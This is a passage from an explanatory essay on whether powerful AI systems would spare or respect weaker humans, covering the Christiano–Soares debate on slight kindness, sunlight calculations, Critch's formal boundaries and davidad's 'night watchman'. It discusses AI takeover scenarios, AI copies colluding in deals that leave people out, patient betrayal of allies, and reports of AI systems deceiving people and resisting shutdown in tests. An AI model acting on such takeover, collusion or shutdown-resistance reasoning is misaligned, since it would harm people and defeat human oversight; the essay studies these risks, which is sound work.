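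In a comment on *Being nicer than Clippy*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave several reasons to think that such protections may not last. Boundaries may be enforceable only while technology is immature. For instance, it might be much easier to build microscopic robots that ignore boundaries than to build robots that respect them, or any defence that keeps the first kind out. Cooperation might also stop being an advantage. A human who wants allies has to be generous, charming or willing to share the spoils, whereas an AI system could make more copies of itself, perhaps on chips taken from its rivals. Byrnes also observed that few humans act sincerely for years and then betray their allies as soon as they would gain from it, because most people's sociability is real and smart sociopaths tend to be impatient. Future AI systems might be both insincere and patient enough to do this.

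Byrnes was listing other people's beliefs and took no strong position on them. Technical progress also does not always help the attacker, as Laine's example of encryption shows. But Byrnes's point about copies is a problem for anyone who relies on AI systems to keep each other in check, because copies of one system may not behave like separate parties.

Even AI systems that remained separate might find ways to trust each other that leave people out. Byrnes wondered how one AI could prove to another that it actually ran the code it had handed over for inspection. Carl Shulman, another commenter, answered that the two could openly build a third AI to carry out their deal, then take turns transferring their resources to it, a little at a time. A party can join such a deal only if it has resources the others want. People who had none would be in the position of Hume's creatures, except that several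 masters would have agreed about them.

### Whether law binds the strongest

If we rely on law instead of values, somebody still has to enforce the law. Hobbes did not think that a sovereign's own law could restrain him. In his discussion of the liberty of subjects, he argued that nothing a sovereign does to a subject can properly be called injustice, because every subject is the author of everything the sovereign does. In his view, the sovereign answers only to the laws of nature, as a subject of God. Hobbes does mention rebellion as the natural punishment of princes who govern negligently. But a ruler who did not believe in God and whose army consisted of machines would have little reason to fear either God or rebellion.

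Law can restrain parties who don't believe in it when several of them hold power. Suppose three equally strong factions share a city, and all of them privately despise its constitution. If one attacks another, the third joins the victim, and the attacker is outmatched two to one. All three therefore obey the constitution. If one faction then becomes three times as strong, it outmatches the other two combined by three to two, and if the stronger side always wins, the constitution no longer restrains it. This kind of restraint requires that no party be stronger than all the rest combined.

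It also requires the other factions to act, which is less certain. Each would prefer that someone else did the fighting, and each might accept a bribe to stay out of it. They can act together more easily if they share a conviction that certain acts are intolerable. Cynical factions lack that conviction, but it would help them even if they only wanted to protect themselves.

The city's poor have more to fear. If they live in a quarter with no strength of its own, the three factions can keep the peace among themselves for generations and still agree to divide that quarter. One reader of Laine's essay described the nuclear order in somewhat similar terms. The United States and the Soviet Union built overwhelming nuclear arsenals as soon as they could, then worked together to deny such weapons to everyone else. The reader was glad they did, because it helped to preserve the world. Still, two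 rivals who feared each other had cooperated to keep third parties weaker.

The poor quarter is safe if two of the three factions would fight for it because they think robbing it is wrong, even if the third has no scruples. An advantage of dispersed power is that the strongest party need not be ethical, as long as the people who are ethical can together defeat it or refuse to carry out its orders. Law and a balance of power can therefore reduce how much conscience a society needs, but if nobody with power has any, they protect only those who can protect themselves.

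### Comparable power for a time

Yudkowsky usually pictures a world in which AI systems have all the power or, by some miracle, humans do. Carlsmith hopes that niceness will still be an advantage in an earlier period, when AI systems and humans may be evenly matched, "at least in expectation".

That last phrase widens his claim considerably, to cover a period when one side will end up dominant but neither yet knows which. The first row of the table shows this for the disputed land. Each side has an even chance of winning and expects 40 from a fight, so both would rather split the undamaged land evenly. Carlsmith is especially interested in arrangements that would give AI systems with different values a reason, in advance, to work with humans on a broadly fair and legitimate project. Nobody would have to trust a single concentration of power, human or artificial. He leaves the details for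 later.

The two sides would make the agreement under the conditions in the table's first row, but might have to keep it under those in the last. Once one side knows that it would win and that the other can no longer damage anything, it could take all 100 by breaking its promise. The agreement would survive only if its terms had kept power divided, or if the dominant side thought it wrong to break its word. During a period of rough equality, the weaker side still has something to bargain with, and its best use of that is to get power divided in ways that will be hard to undo.

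Both sides would also have to judge their relative strength correctly. An AI system that overestimated its lead might attack while people could still do it serious harm, and a government that overestimated its lead might see no need to offer terms. The Europeans in Hume's example similarly overestimated their advantage over people who could still fight back.

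## The dispute over whether slight kindness would protect the weak

In the example of the disputed land, a stronger party that can win without doing any damage takes everything, because land is all it cares about. Suppose it also cares very slightly about its neighbour, enough to give up at most a trillionth of its wealth for his sake. The neighbour is as helpless as before, but he now survives if sparing him takes less than that, which it might if the stronger party is rich enough. In the inequality G > pL + m, the moral objection m is tiny, but the gain G may be even smaller.

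Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that slight kindness of this sort gives people a real chance of surviving even if AI systems take over. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think it offers very little protection. Christiano and Soares argued about it on LessWrong, an online forum, mostly in comments under an essay in which Soares claimed that AI systems would not come to care about other kinds of mind unless somebody worked out how to make them care.

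### What an indifferent AI would do

Soares's case starts with the claim, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI indifferent to people would still kill everyone. It could burn plants and animals for energy. It would probably also collect the Sun's light for its own use, and Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them would make the first one safer.

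Soares accepts that creatures sometimes survive after they stop being useful. The number of horses fell sharply once people had cars, but some remain because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having humans around might keep them for the same reason, so long as it didn't prefer whatever it could make out of their atoms. But Soares thinks nobody yet knows how to build such an AI. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving AI good values.

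Christiano, commenting under the essay, asked how much the AI would gain by killing people, and guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks people would willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. With so little to gain, even a faint preference about what happens to humans will matter more than the resources. That preference might be hostile, so the small gain alone doesn't show that people would survive, only that one can't predict their fate from the value of their atoms. Another commenter answered the worry about rival superintelligences in a similar way, arguing that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human and still use much less than a trillionth of its resources.

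### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some optimists argue that superintelligences would have no use for Earth simply because the solar system is so large. In 2024, Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* by calculating how much sunlight an AI would give up by leaving Earth its share. He imagined an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that captures all the Sun's light. The AI would have to leave a hole in the shell to keep Earth alive.

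One can check the size of the hole with school geometry. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with a radius R of about 6.4 million metres, at a distance d of about 150 billion metres. At that distance, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth's share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 450 trillionths. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them.

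Yudkowsky compared this with the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 merely because he would hardly notice the loss. People could not count on buying the sunlight either, because they would have to offer the AI more than it could get by using the sunlight itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that Europeans could not always profit more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

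Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault succeeds against the argument from size, which is all he meant it to do. He granted that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something Arnault wanted. Christiano's AI does want something, though very slightly, so that slight desire has to be weighed against what the AI would give up to satisfy it.

A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts. That is many times as much energy as humanity now uses, but only about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If an AI left Earth this much light and nothing else, the planet would freeze. Yudkowsky put the needs of a human body at 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone alive, which is 1/475 of the 380 terawatts. So an AI that gave people a trillionth of the Sun's output could keep them alive in artificial habitats, but could not preserve the Earth they know with that much energy.

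A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that Earth receives. Christiano's threshold for sparing people was also about a billionth. Soares raised the possibility that an AI would destroy people's bodies but store their brains and run them later as simulations. Christiano agreed that this possibility mattered if only a trillionth of the AI's concern was for people, but he didn't think people would have to die at all if the fraction was a billionth.

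The price also falls as the AI spreads. The table assumes that every star is as bright as the Sun.

| Stars the AI controls | Earth's sunlight as a share of its energy | What a trillionth of its energy would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 trillionths | one 450th of Earth's sunlight |
| 450 | 1 trillionth | all of Earth's sunlight |
| 1 million | about one 2,200th of a trillionth | 2,200 times Earth's sunlight |
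| 100 billion | under 5 billionths of a trillionth | over 200 million times Earth's sunlight |

An AI that expects to control a galaxy could spare Earth even if it would give up far less than a trillionth of its resources out of kindness. But it has to decide while it still has only one star, when the sunlight Earth needs is a much larger share of what it has. It can weigh that sunlight against its future resources only if it is patient and nobody is likely to take those resources away.

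Christiano thought that keeping Earth habitable would set an AI back more through delay than through lost sunlight. An AI that built factories as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate long before it finished a Dyson shell, and he guessed that avoiding this would slow it down by about a month. If the AI planned to use its resources for ten billion years, a month would be about eight trillionths of that time. A month would matter much more to an AI that was in a hurry or racing a rival.

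### One kind species

Christiano defined kindness by how much of its resources an agent would spend on helping whatever weak agents happen to exist, including powerless ones, get what they want. He argued that people care a little about whether actual cows get what cows want, beyond enjoying the look of cows in a field. When people kill cows, he said, they do it for something that matters to them. He was confident that humanity would devote more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weak creatures.

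As Christiano understood them, Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% sure that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. He found this confidence strange because humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder than that.

One answer is that people are bad judges of which of their own traits are normal. A species that happens to be kind may single out kindness because it has that trait, then assume that any intelligent creature would be kind. Christiano agreed that expecting AIs to like art would be this kind of mistake, since people would only think to ask about art because they like it themselves. But every species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, has reason to ask whether it will kill them, so humans didn't choose that question because they happen to be kind.

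Christiano also thought that a mind with many drives of different origins has more chances to be kind. He expected minds to be like this, and he saw little in training that would select against very weak kindness. Suppose an AI ends up with 1,000 separate drives, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being kind. If the drives are independent, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they all come from the same feature of its training, the chance may be barely higher than one in 1,000. Nobody has shown that an advanced AI's drives would be as independent as the 63% figure assumes.

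In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to a list of accidents. Humans had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly. The people around them were usually allies. They understood others through empathy, using their own feelings as a guide. They acquired religions and a belief in moral truth. They also evolved relatively little after becoming clever enough to see when kindness didn't benefit them. Christiano estimated that, on this view, aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice and AI systems practically none.

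Christiano thought the list supported his side. If ten things each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds would probably have ten of their own. He added that several small causes make extreme results less likely. One throw of a die often gives a six, but the average of ten throws is rarely close to six. If human kindness is an average of many influences, humans are unlikely to be far kinder than other minds.

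Yudkowsky argues that the chance of humans becoming kind is a poor guide to the chance of an AI becoming kind, because an AI never lived in a small band or needed an ally. Christiano replied that other influences could make an AI kind, some of which look stronger than those that shaped humans. Developers train AI systems to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and to behave in ways people like. Yudkowsky expects this training to produce only distant substitutes for kindness. Similarly, evolution made people enjoy sex and rich food because these helped them reproduce, and people now use condoms and eat ice cream. But human kindness did extend to strangers and animals who could never repay it, and Christiano objected that Yudkowsky gave no good reason why an AI's motives should carry over to new circumstances so much worse than human motives did.

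Christiano was most impressed by the last item on the list, which was that evolution shaped human feelings while people were fairly stupid, but developers go on training an AI after it has become clever. If kindness repeatedly lowers the AI's reward, the AI may learn to do without it. Christiano thought this would happen only if kindness was a disadvantage in training. He conceded that long training on cases where it was a serious liability would eventually remove it, which makes its survival depend on what companies reward.

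### Pseudokindness

Soares granted that if an AI cared enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on weak agents "in precisely the right way", people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that the AI would find the right way. He called the property Christiano described "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" suggested too much.

Soares even doubted that humans have this kind of kindness. If he could satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish for $5, he might do so. But if the same $5 would let the fish become wiser creatures who understood friendship, he would buy them that instead, whether or not today's fish want it. The low price doesn't protect the fish, because Soares would spend the money on a future he prefers to the one they want. An AI might likewise use the trillionth of its resources it set aside for people to turn them into something it likes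 better.

Even an AI that wanted to satisfy people's preferences would have to decide which preferences count. If it granted wishes, only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It might instead go by what people say they want, what they do, or what they would want after long thought. Soares asked what it would do with a baby, and whether it should make the baby grow up. He thought an AI could work out which answer humans would consider right, but would have no reason to prefer that answer.

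Christiano found this picture of kindness unrealistic because people who discover that a creature hates their help usually try something else. He imagined a weaker species, as articulate as humans, discussing whether the humans approaching their planet will murder them. One of them hopes that the humans care a little and will leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will improve the species' society in a way its members would consider as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second was perhaps right about some utilitarians but wrong about most humans, since most people's idea of respecting someone's preferences includes letting them run their own affairs.

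Soares answered that the creatures might never object. They could approve of each change and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Someone might ask an AI for less grief, then for less attachment to the people who cause it, until she no longer cared about anyone. Soares worried about giving weak creatures power before they were wise. He said that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power.

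A reader asked why the strong couldn't just leave the aliens alone if they were afraid of ruining them. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, suggested that non-interference was a good first approximation to pseudokindness, because talk of satisfying preferences encourages the strong to intervene. This is close to liberal ethics. An AI that respects someone's domain needs to know what belongs to her, which is usually easier than knowing what she would want after a thousand years of reflection. It can leave a baby to its parents, for example. Soares's choice about the fish shows how a benevolent agent might still interfere, since he has a meddling preference about what fish should become and nothing in his example stops him from acting on it.

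In response to Christiano's argument, Soares said he now found it somewhat more likely that an AI with random drives would keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers", and he gave this at least one chance in 1,000. These people would survive but lose control of their own bodies and minds.

Oliver Habryka expected the concept of kindness to stop making sense to an AI as it thought harder about it. People once made offerings to spirits they believed made their crops grow. Modern farmers don't feel cruel for having stopped, because they no longer think "spirit" refers to anything. He suggested that a superintelligence might come to regard "the preferences of existing weak agents" as an equally confused idea. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this seemed to imply that most humans, after enough reflection, would let people die who wanted to live, which he found implausible. The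 comparison with spirits is also imperfect, because farmers stopped making offerings when they stopped believing in spirits, while an AI that had studied humans would know that humans exist and object to dying.

### When other desires weigh more

Humans probably spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but they spend vastly more on raising and killing animals for meat, eggs and milk. Even a farmer's sincere affection for a cow does not make her safe. A commenter in a later discussion cited this difference in spending against Christiano.

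Greater wealth won't necessarily save cows. Soares observed that once people can grow meat in laboratories, the number of cows may collapse. People would then have no reason to slaughter cows, but also less reason to keep them.

From the start, Christiano was arguing only against the view that AI would use people for atoms because it hardly cared either way. He agreed that it might have stronger desires incompatible with human survival, or might care what happened to people in ways they wouldn't like. One critic asked why an AI that picked up a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power over others, or of an enemy's suffering. Christiano thought spite less likely, because an AI has little to gain from it in training. But an AI that learns from people could acquire some of their worse desires too.

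Competition could also make even slight kindness a serious disadvantage, because if many AI systems fight for resources, those that use any on humans may lose to those that don't. Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that an AI that cares about people can still put its long-run power first, act exactly like its ruthless rivals for as long as necessary, and be kind once it has won. But people may not survive that long without help. If the race boils the oceans, for example, somebody has to build shelters before it ends. Greenblatt conceded that an AI that gives humans only a millionth or a billionth of its concern might be unable to provide them, although he was optimistic that AI systems would reach some agreement first.

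These dangers explain why Christiano, despite his arguments about kindness, put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AI systems. AI systems as a group gain almost nothing by moving a few days faster, but one of them can gain a much larger share at its rivals' expense. Fairly weak AI systems might also kill many people during a takeover, for instance to carry out threats or because they couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. Or an AI might want something that leaves no room for people, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He considered death from pure indifference possible, but less likely than any of these.

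Kindness accounted for only part of his remaining 50%. He gave more weight to reasons an AI might have to cooperate, such as the chance that other powerful beings would reward it for sparing people. Soares said the versions of this idea he had looked at seemed like mumbo-jumbo.

Another commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over, then lowered this to about 20%. All these numbers are personal guesses, because nobody has observed a takeover. Christiano also thought a takeover would be a grave and probably mistaken step even if everyone lived, because people would lose control of nearly all of the future.

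### Alien drives and human concepts

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soon afterwards, Carlsmith examined the book's central argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* According to his summary of the argument, developers who use current methods will end up with AI systems motivated by a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour in training. The world that such a system most wants will be worthless by human standards, and a superintelligent system will be able to take over and create that world.

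The book also argues that at least one of an AI's many preferences will probably be open-ended, so that a little more matter or energy will always serve it. Christiano's argument for kindness has the same form. An AI with 1,000 unrelated drives might easily have one for ever more sunlight and another for keeping people alive. But an AI may not act on every drive it has. Carlsmith raises this objection to the book, because a stronger aversion to seizing power or a fear of failing may still hold back an AI with one ambitious drive. The objection applies equally to Christiano, because an AI with one kind drive may still kill people for the sake of its other drives.

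Carlsmith is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI's drives will be so strange. Their book relies heavily on a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for how many copies of their genes they passed on, directly or through relatives. No early human had any idea of this, so evolution couldn't make people aim at it and gave them hunger and lust instead. Developers, by contrast, first train an AI system on an enormous amount of human writing, from which it learns what people mean by "honest", "helpful" and "harmless". When they later reward it for behaving well, it already has the concepts they want it to act on.

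A person can understand honesty without being honest, as successful fraudsters do. Carlsmith claims only that an AI is more likely to acquire human-like motives if it has human concepts early. He adds that researchers who look inside AI systems often find human concepts, but admits that they may be more likely to find whatever they can recognise. He also thinks that pessimists treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that AI is dangerous, so they should treat good behaviour in those situations as some evidence that it isn't. When he wrote, AI systems had deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly for goals that people could understand, such as completing a task.

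If Carlsmith is right, Soares's narrow target becomes easier to hit. The usual human way of caring about the weak may be rare among all possible ways, but an AI trained on millions of accounts of people helping each other has been exposed to the idea that one should ask first and stop when the other person says no. It has also been trained on accounts of slavery and conquest, often written by people who approved of them, so later training has to favour the better examples of how humans treat the weak.

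Carlsmith doesn't think an AI's motives have to match human ones exactly. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some odd cases. This AI may still refuse to lie whenever it matters. He compares it to a computer that can pick out most photographs of cats even if its idea of a cat is slightly wrong. The errors matter much more if the computer tries to create the most cat-like image possible, because it then searches for whatever best fits its idea.

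The same difference affects how an AI might care about people. An AI that looks for the best possible way to satisfy human preferences pushes its concept of a preference to extremes where it may fail, and Soares has good reason to fear the result. An AI that only rules out killing people or altering them against their will has an easier task, more like sorting photographs. Slight kindness is therefore safer if it leads an AI to leave people alone than if it leads the AI to try to improve them. But the AI's reluctance to break that rule would have to outweigh everything it could gain by breaking it, and a trillionth of its concern might not be enough.

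Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he published the essay, still finds it plausible that AI systems built by current methods will have quite alien motives. He is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability, whose chances to seize power can still be restricted. He hopes these systems will help researchers find a better way to build superintelligence, because he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to make a superintelligence refuse power over people.

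## The case that respect for boundaries is not peculiar to humans

Some researchers suspect that boundaries are so basic to living things that many kinds of mind would come to respect them. Carlsmith declined to make that claim about liberal ethics. If these researchers are right, restraint depends less on how human history happened to go, and an AI with alien drives might show it too.

### A safe place to walk away to

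Economists describe an agent by a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that utility theory leaves out the layer that living systems need to separate them from their surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border.

The omission matters in bargaining. Theories usually start from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. John Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over that fallback. Suppose two people are dividing 100, and either could go home and earn 20 alone. If the first gets x, the product is (x − 20)(80 − x), which is largest when x is 50. Now suppose the first can burn down the second's home and go unpunished, which cuts the second's fallback to 0. The product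 becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), and the first gets 60. The even split therefore depended on the second person's home being safe.

Critch therefore asks what protects each party's fallback before the talks begin, which may be a strong physical barrier or a social convention. If there is neither, he asks whether the parties would have agreed, before they knew which positions they would occupy, to respect each other's boundaries. A very powerful agent can break the barrier and ignore the convention, which leaves only the hypothetical agreement to protect the weak.

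### The definition

Later in the same sequence, Critch defines a boundary mathematically. He divides the state of the world at each moment t into a system's interior V (the "viscera"), its environment E, and the boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part P, through which the environment affects the system, and an active part A, through which the system affects the environment. In a cell, P includes the receptors that detect chemicals outside, and A includes the pumps that push substances out.

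If the boundary were perfect, all influence between inside and outside would pass through P and A. Statisticians call such a layer a Markov blanket. Critch measures how far a real system falls short of this by its infiltration:

I( V₍t+1₎, A₍t+1₎ ; E₍t₎ | V₍t₎, A₍t₎, P₍t₎ )

The symbol I stands for conditional mutual information. Here it measures how much looking at the environment would improve a prediction of the system's next interior state and action, if one already knew everything about the system and its boundary. Critch then combines the values over time, for instance by averaging them. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, and covers what leaks out without passing through the system's actions. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's definition, defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov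 blanket.

A household shows what this includes. Let P be what the residents see through the windows and hear at the door, and A what they say and hand out. Suppose each event below happens on a random half of all nights.

| Event | Infiltration that night |
|---|---|
| An unseen burglar comes through the roof and takes the television | 1 bit |
| The neighbour's heating, which the residents can't detect from inside, warms the shared wall | 1 bit |
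| A friend asks at the door for the television, and the residents always lend it | 0 |
| A fraudster at the door talks the residents into handing it over | 0 |

The definition correctly distinguishes the burglar from the friend. Critch illustrates the same distinction with two single-celled creatures that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary, because each opens its membrane according to its own decision rule, the process that turns what it senses into what it does.

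The other two rows are less encouraging. The warm wall scores the same as the burglary because bits measure influence, not harm. The fraudster scores zero because he used the front door. One commenter on the plain-language account similarly argued that knowing an attacker can reach you only through the expected channels doesn't help much. Critch elsewhere proposes a separate norm for this, that someone allowed to influence another person's beliefs should give her true and helpful ones. The norm is sensible, but measuring infiltration can't show whether someone has followed it.

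The score also depends on which events we consider possible. If the street is always empty, even a house with no walls has zero infiltration. A good test has to cover what would happen if someone tried to get in, which requires judging which attempts are realistic. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) treats separation as a matter of degree that varies from place to place, and finds that a perfectly separated region couldn't learn anything about what is outside it. So every living thing must let some influence in, and someone has to decide how much unwanted influence counts as a violation. Mathematicians haven't settled on one formalism either. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) reports that each participant at an April 2024 workshop on boundaries was silently translating what the others said into a different mathematical framework.

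Even a perfect measure of separation wouldn't show who is entitled to what. A locked garage has the same physical boundary whether the car inside is stolen or not. One commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* asked when Critch would disregard a boundary that people had drawn wrongly. Liberal ethics answers such questions with ideas about ownership and consent, which the information measure doesn't supply.

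### Would many civilisations agree?

Critch nevertheless thinks the definition has a great advantage over human preferences, because another kind of mind can detect a boundary without sharing anyone's tastes. Mutual information and causation mean the same thing everywhere. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he believes some principles for respecting boundaries are "not unique to humans" and simple enough to transfer between species. He suspects that strangers would naturally agree on boundaries, much as two people who had lost each other in a city might both think of meeting at the main railway station. He labels this speculation and thinks there is a theorem to be found.

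*Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) extended the idea to civilisations that can never meet or communicate. Suppose one civilisation values animal welfare and another values beautiful paperclips. Each might do something the other values because it reasons that the other is doing the same. This is called acausal trade because neither side's action causes the other's. Critch thinks it would be more efficient for each civilisation to ask what nearly all of them would approve of. They would then converge on general norms, as humans try to do in moral philosophy.

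This seems circular, because each civilisation follows the norm only if it expects the others to, and they are all waiting for each other. Critch answers with a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x mean "everyone keeps the norm" and □x mean "x can be proved". Suppose everyone is disposed to keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true:

□(□x → x) → x

If x could be proved, then the weaker statement □x → x could be proved too, which would trigger everyone's disposition and make x true. This reasoning is itself a proof of □x → x, so it triggers the disposition unconditionally, and everyone keeps the norm.

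Critch expects civilisations to settle on norms about boundaries, among others, because moral beings need boundaries to exist and function. He thinks "Get my consent before entering my home" is more likely to become such a norm than a rule about following fashion. On a cosmic scale, the same norm would require aliens to get some form of consent before visiting Earth.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if many civilisations would approve of a norm, the strong would keep it towards the weak. Payor's lemma assumes agents who are already disposed to cooperate on certain terms. It doesn't show why an agent that could take its neighbour's land without losing anything should adopt that disposition. One commenter asked why aliens would refrain from visiting Earth without permission when humans have so little to contribute to this cosmic society. Humans would then be in the position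 of Hume's powerless creatures.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why civilisations wouldn't combine their values into a single utility function. He added that if most civilisations lose control of their AI, this society may consist largely of AI systems that nobody intended. Critch replied that merging values is risky and needs boundaries. For example, one party might exaggerate its preferences to gain a larger share, so the others must decide whether and how far to merge with it. This gives bargainers a good reason to respect each other's boundaries, but not the boundaries of those with nothing to bargain with.

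The weak might do better if membership depended on conduct instead of strength. A reader of *Acausal normalcy* imagined the cooperators as everyone who honestly tries to work out the norms and keep them. Weak humans could qualify, although their treatment of animals might count against them. But the strong would still need a reason to choose this test over one that favoured them.

Critch claims little about what this means for AI safety. He points out that humans often break such norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them.

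### A guardian with a narrow job

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher usually known as davidad, wants people to build the norm into machines rather than wait for machines to discover it. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) collects his statements on the subject. "MVP" stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of something that works. Davidad's favourite goal for early powerful AI was "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considered far less ambitious and idiosyncratic than "human values". An AI with this goal wouldn't need to know what makes a good life. It might stop violence and pandemics but leave cancer alone, because a cancer grows inside the patient's own boundary.

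Davidad also thinks somebody has to enforce the rule. If new AI systems with alien minds may appear, he believes the world needs a "night watchman" that can credibly threaten force, though perhaps only to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. Other people could then have their own AI systems, because the watchman would stop them from going to war. In the inequality G > pL + m, he relies on a large pL for everyone except the watchman, which nobody can punish. He accepts that the world could not recover if the watchman ever failed.

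He proposed a goal for the watchman that one can write as

U = min over all citizens i of (−vᵢ, −sᵢ)

Here vᵢ is how badly others violate citizen i's boundary, and sᵢ is how far she falls short of a basic share of natural resources. Because the watchman judges the world by its worst-off citizen, it can't sacrifice one person for the comfort of millions. But if a murder scores 5 and a home search scores 1, the watchman would search every home in the world to prevent a single murder, since that raises U from −5 to −1.

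In a later plan, davidad relied less on the machine's goals. Engineers would confine a superintelligence and use it only to get plans for limited tasks. Each plan would have to provably meet safety conditions, including respect for people's natural boundaries. He noted that this could work even if the AI never valued humans for their own sake. The restraint would then come from the people who check the plans and can reject them.

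### The surgeon and the empty shelves

A commenter on the compilation doubted that any simple rule about boundaries could keep people safe, citing examples such as a surgeon, who acts ethically even though she cuts into a patient's body. The compilation's author replied that a patient who has consented suffers no violation, which fits Critch's two cells. That reply doesn't cover someone brought in unconscious after a car crash. Doctors operate because they assume the patient would agree, and they can't assume this without some idea of what people want, which the boundary approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

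In the second, more serious example, an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. They starve, though the AI has not touched anyone. In Critch's terms, the harm reaches people through the ordinary channel, as empty shelves they can see, so infiltration can be zero throughout.

The compilation's author suggested that the AI would be breaking a promise, and that this takes something from a person who has built her plans on the promise. That argument works if the AI made a promise, but people might come to depend on the AI without one. Davidad's formula gives some protection, because the watchman must also secure everyone's basic share of natural resources. But people who no longer know how to farm can starve even if they have good land. Davidad has since distinguished respect from concern and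 cooperation, following the philosopher Garrett Cullity. The starving people need concern, or at least someone who will keep cooperating with them.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) focuses on what people are able to do instead of what crosses their boundaries. It proposes an AI that tries to preserve people's power to pursue a wide range of possible goals, so the AI doesn't need to know which goals they actually have. Such an AI would count starvation heavily against a plan, because starving people can achieve very little. It would do the same for the earlier stage, in which people lose the ability to run their own economy. This approach handles the example better than Critch's definition does, but it gives the AI a reason to intervene whenever people are about to limit their own options, as Jim arguably does with his drink.

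### Recognising a boundary and keeping to it

Such a definition would help engineers and courts determine when an agent has crossed a boundary. But it does not change the inequality for an agent that already knows it is crossing one and expects to profit.

Current AI systems often fail to notice a boundary in the first place. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on harmless-sounding requests with risky consequences. When a boundary was only implied by material the agents had found, most failures came from not recognising it. Agents also often ignored social boundaries, such as those around personal information, and did what the user asked. *AgentBoundary* (2026), which uses "boundary" to mean the limits of what an agent may do, tested systems on 2,787 families of tasks and found none that reliably both completed authorised work and blocked hidden harm. These results are evidence against the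 hope that boundaries are obvious to any capable mind, although social boundaries depend much more on human custom than Critch's membranes do.

An agent that recognises boundaries perfectly may still have reasons to cross them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) suggests that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power is at least partly rivalrous, since one agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. An agent that seeks power would then also try, to some extent, to weaken everyone else. The paper leaves a formal treatment of this to later work. It also leaves open how much moral principles would change these conclusions, and notes that an agent with principles about its own actions might still tend, on balance, to choose whatever makes it more powerful.

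## Whether a moral constraint survives great power and long reflection

In the inequality G > pL + m, a large enough gain outweighs the moral objection, m. Many philosophers think this misrepresents morality. In their view, a decent person does not weigh a murder against its benefits, so more power gives her no new reason to commit one. If an agent could think this way and keep doing so, its restraint would not depend on its power.

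### Constraints and goals

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he described rights as side constraints, meaning limits on how an agent may pursue its goals rather than goals themselves. The difference matters when one violation would prevent several others. Suppose a mob will murder five people unless the police hang an innocent man for a crime. Police who aim to minimise violations of rights will hang him, because that results in one violation instead of five. Nozick called this aim a "utilitarianism of rights". Police who treat rights as side constraints may try to hold back the mob, but they may not hang the man, even if the mob then murders the five.

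Nozick's reason is that people are separate from one another. An introduction to his ideas (Essential Scholars, 2022) quotes his remark that a person's life "is the only life he has". The hanging would greatly benefit the five survivors but not the man who was hanged. Davidad's "night watchman" is named after Nozick's minimal state, but Nozick would not let it search every home in the world to prevent one murder, because the searches would themselves violate rights.

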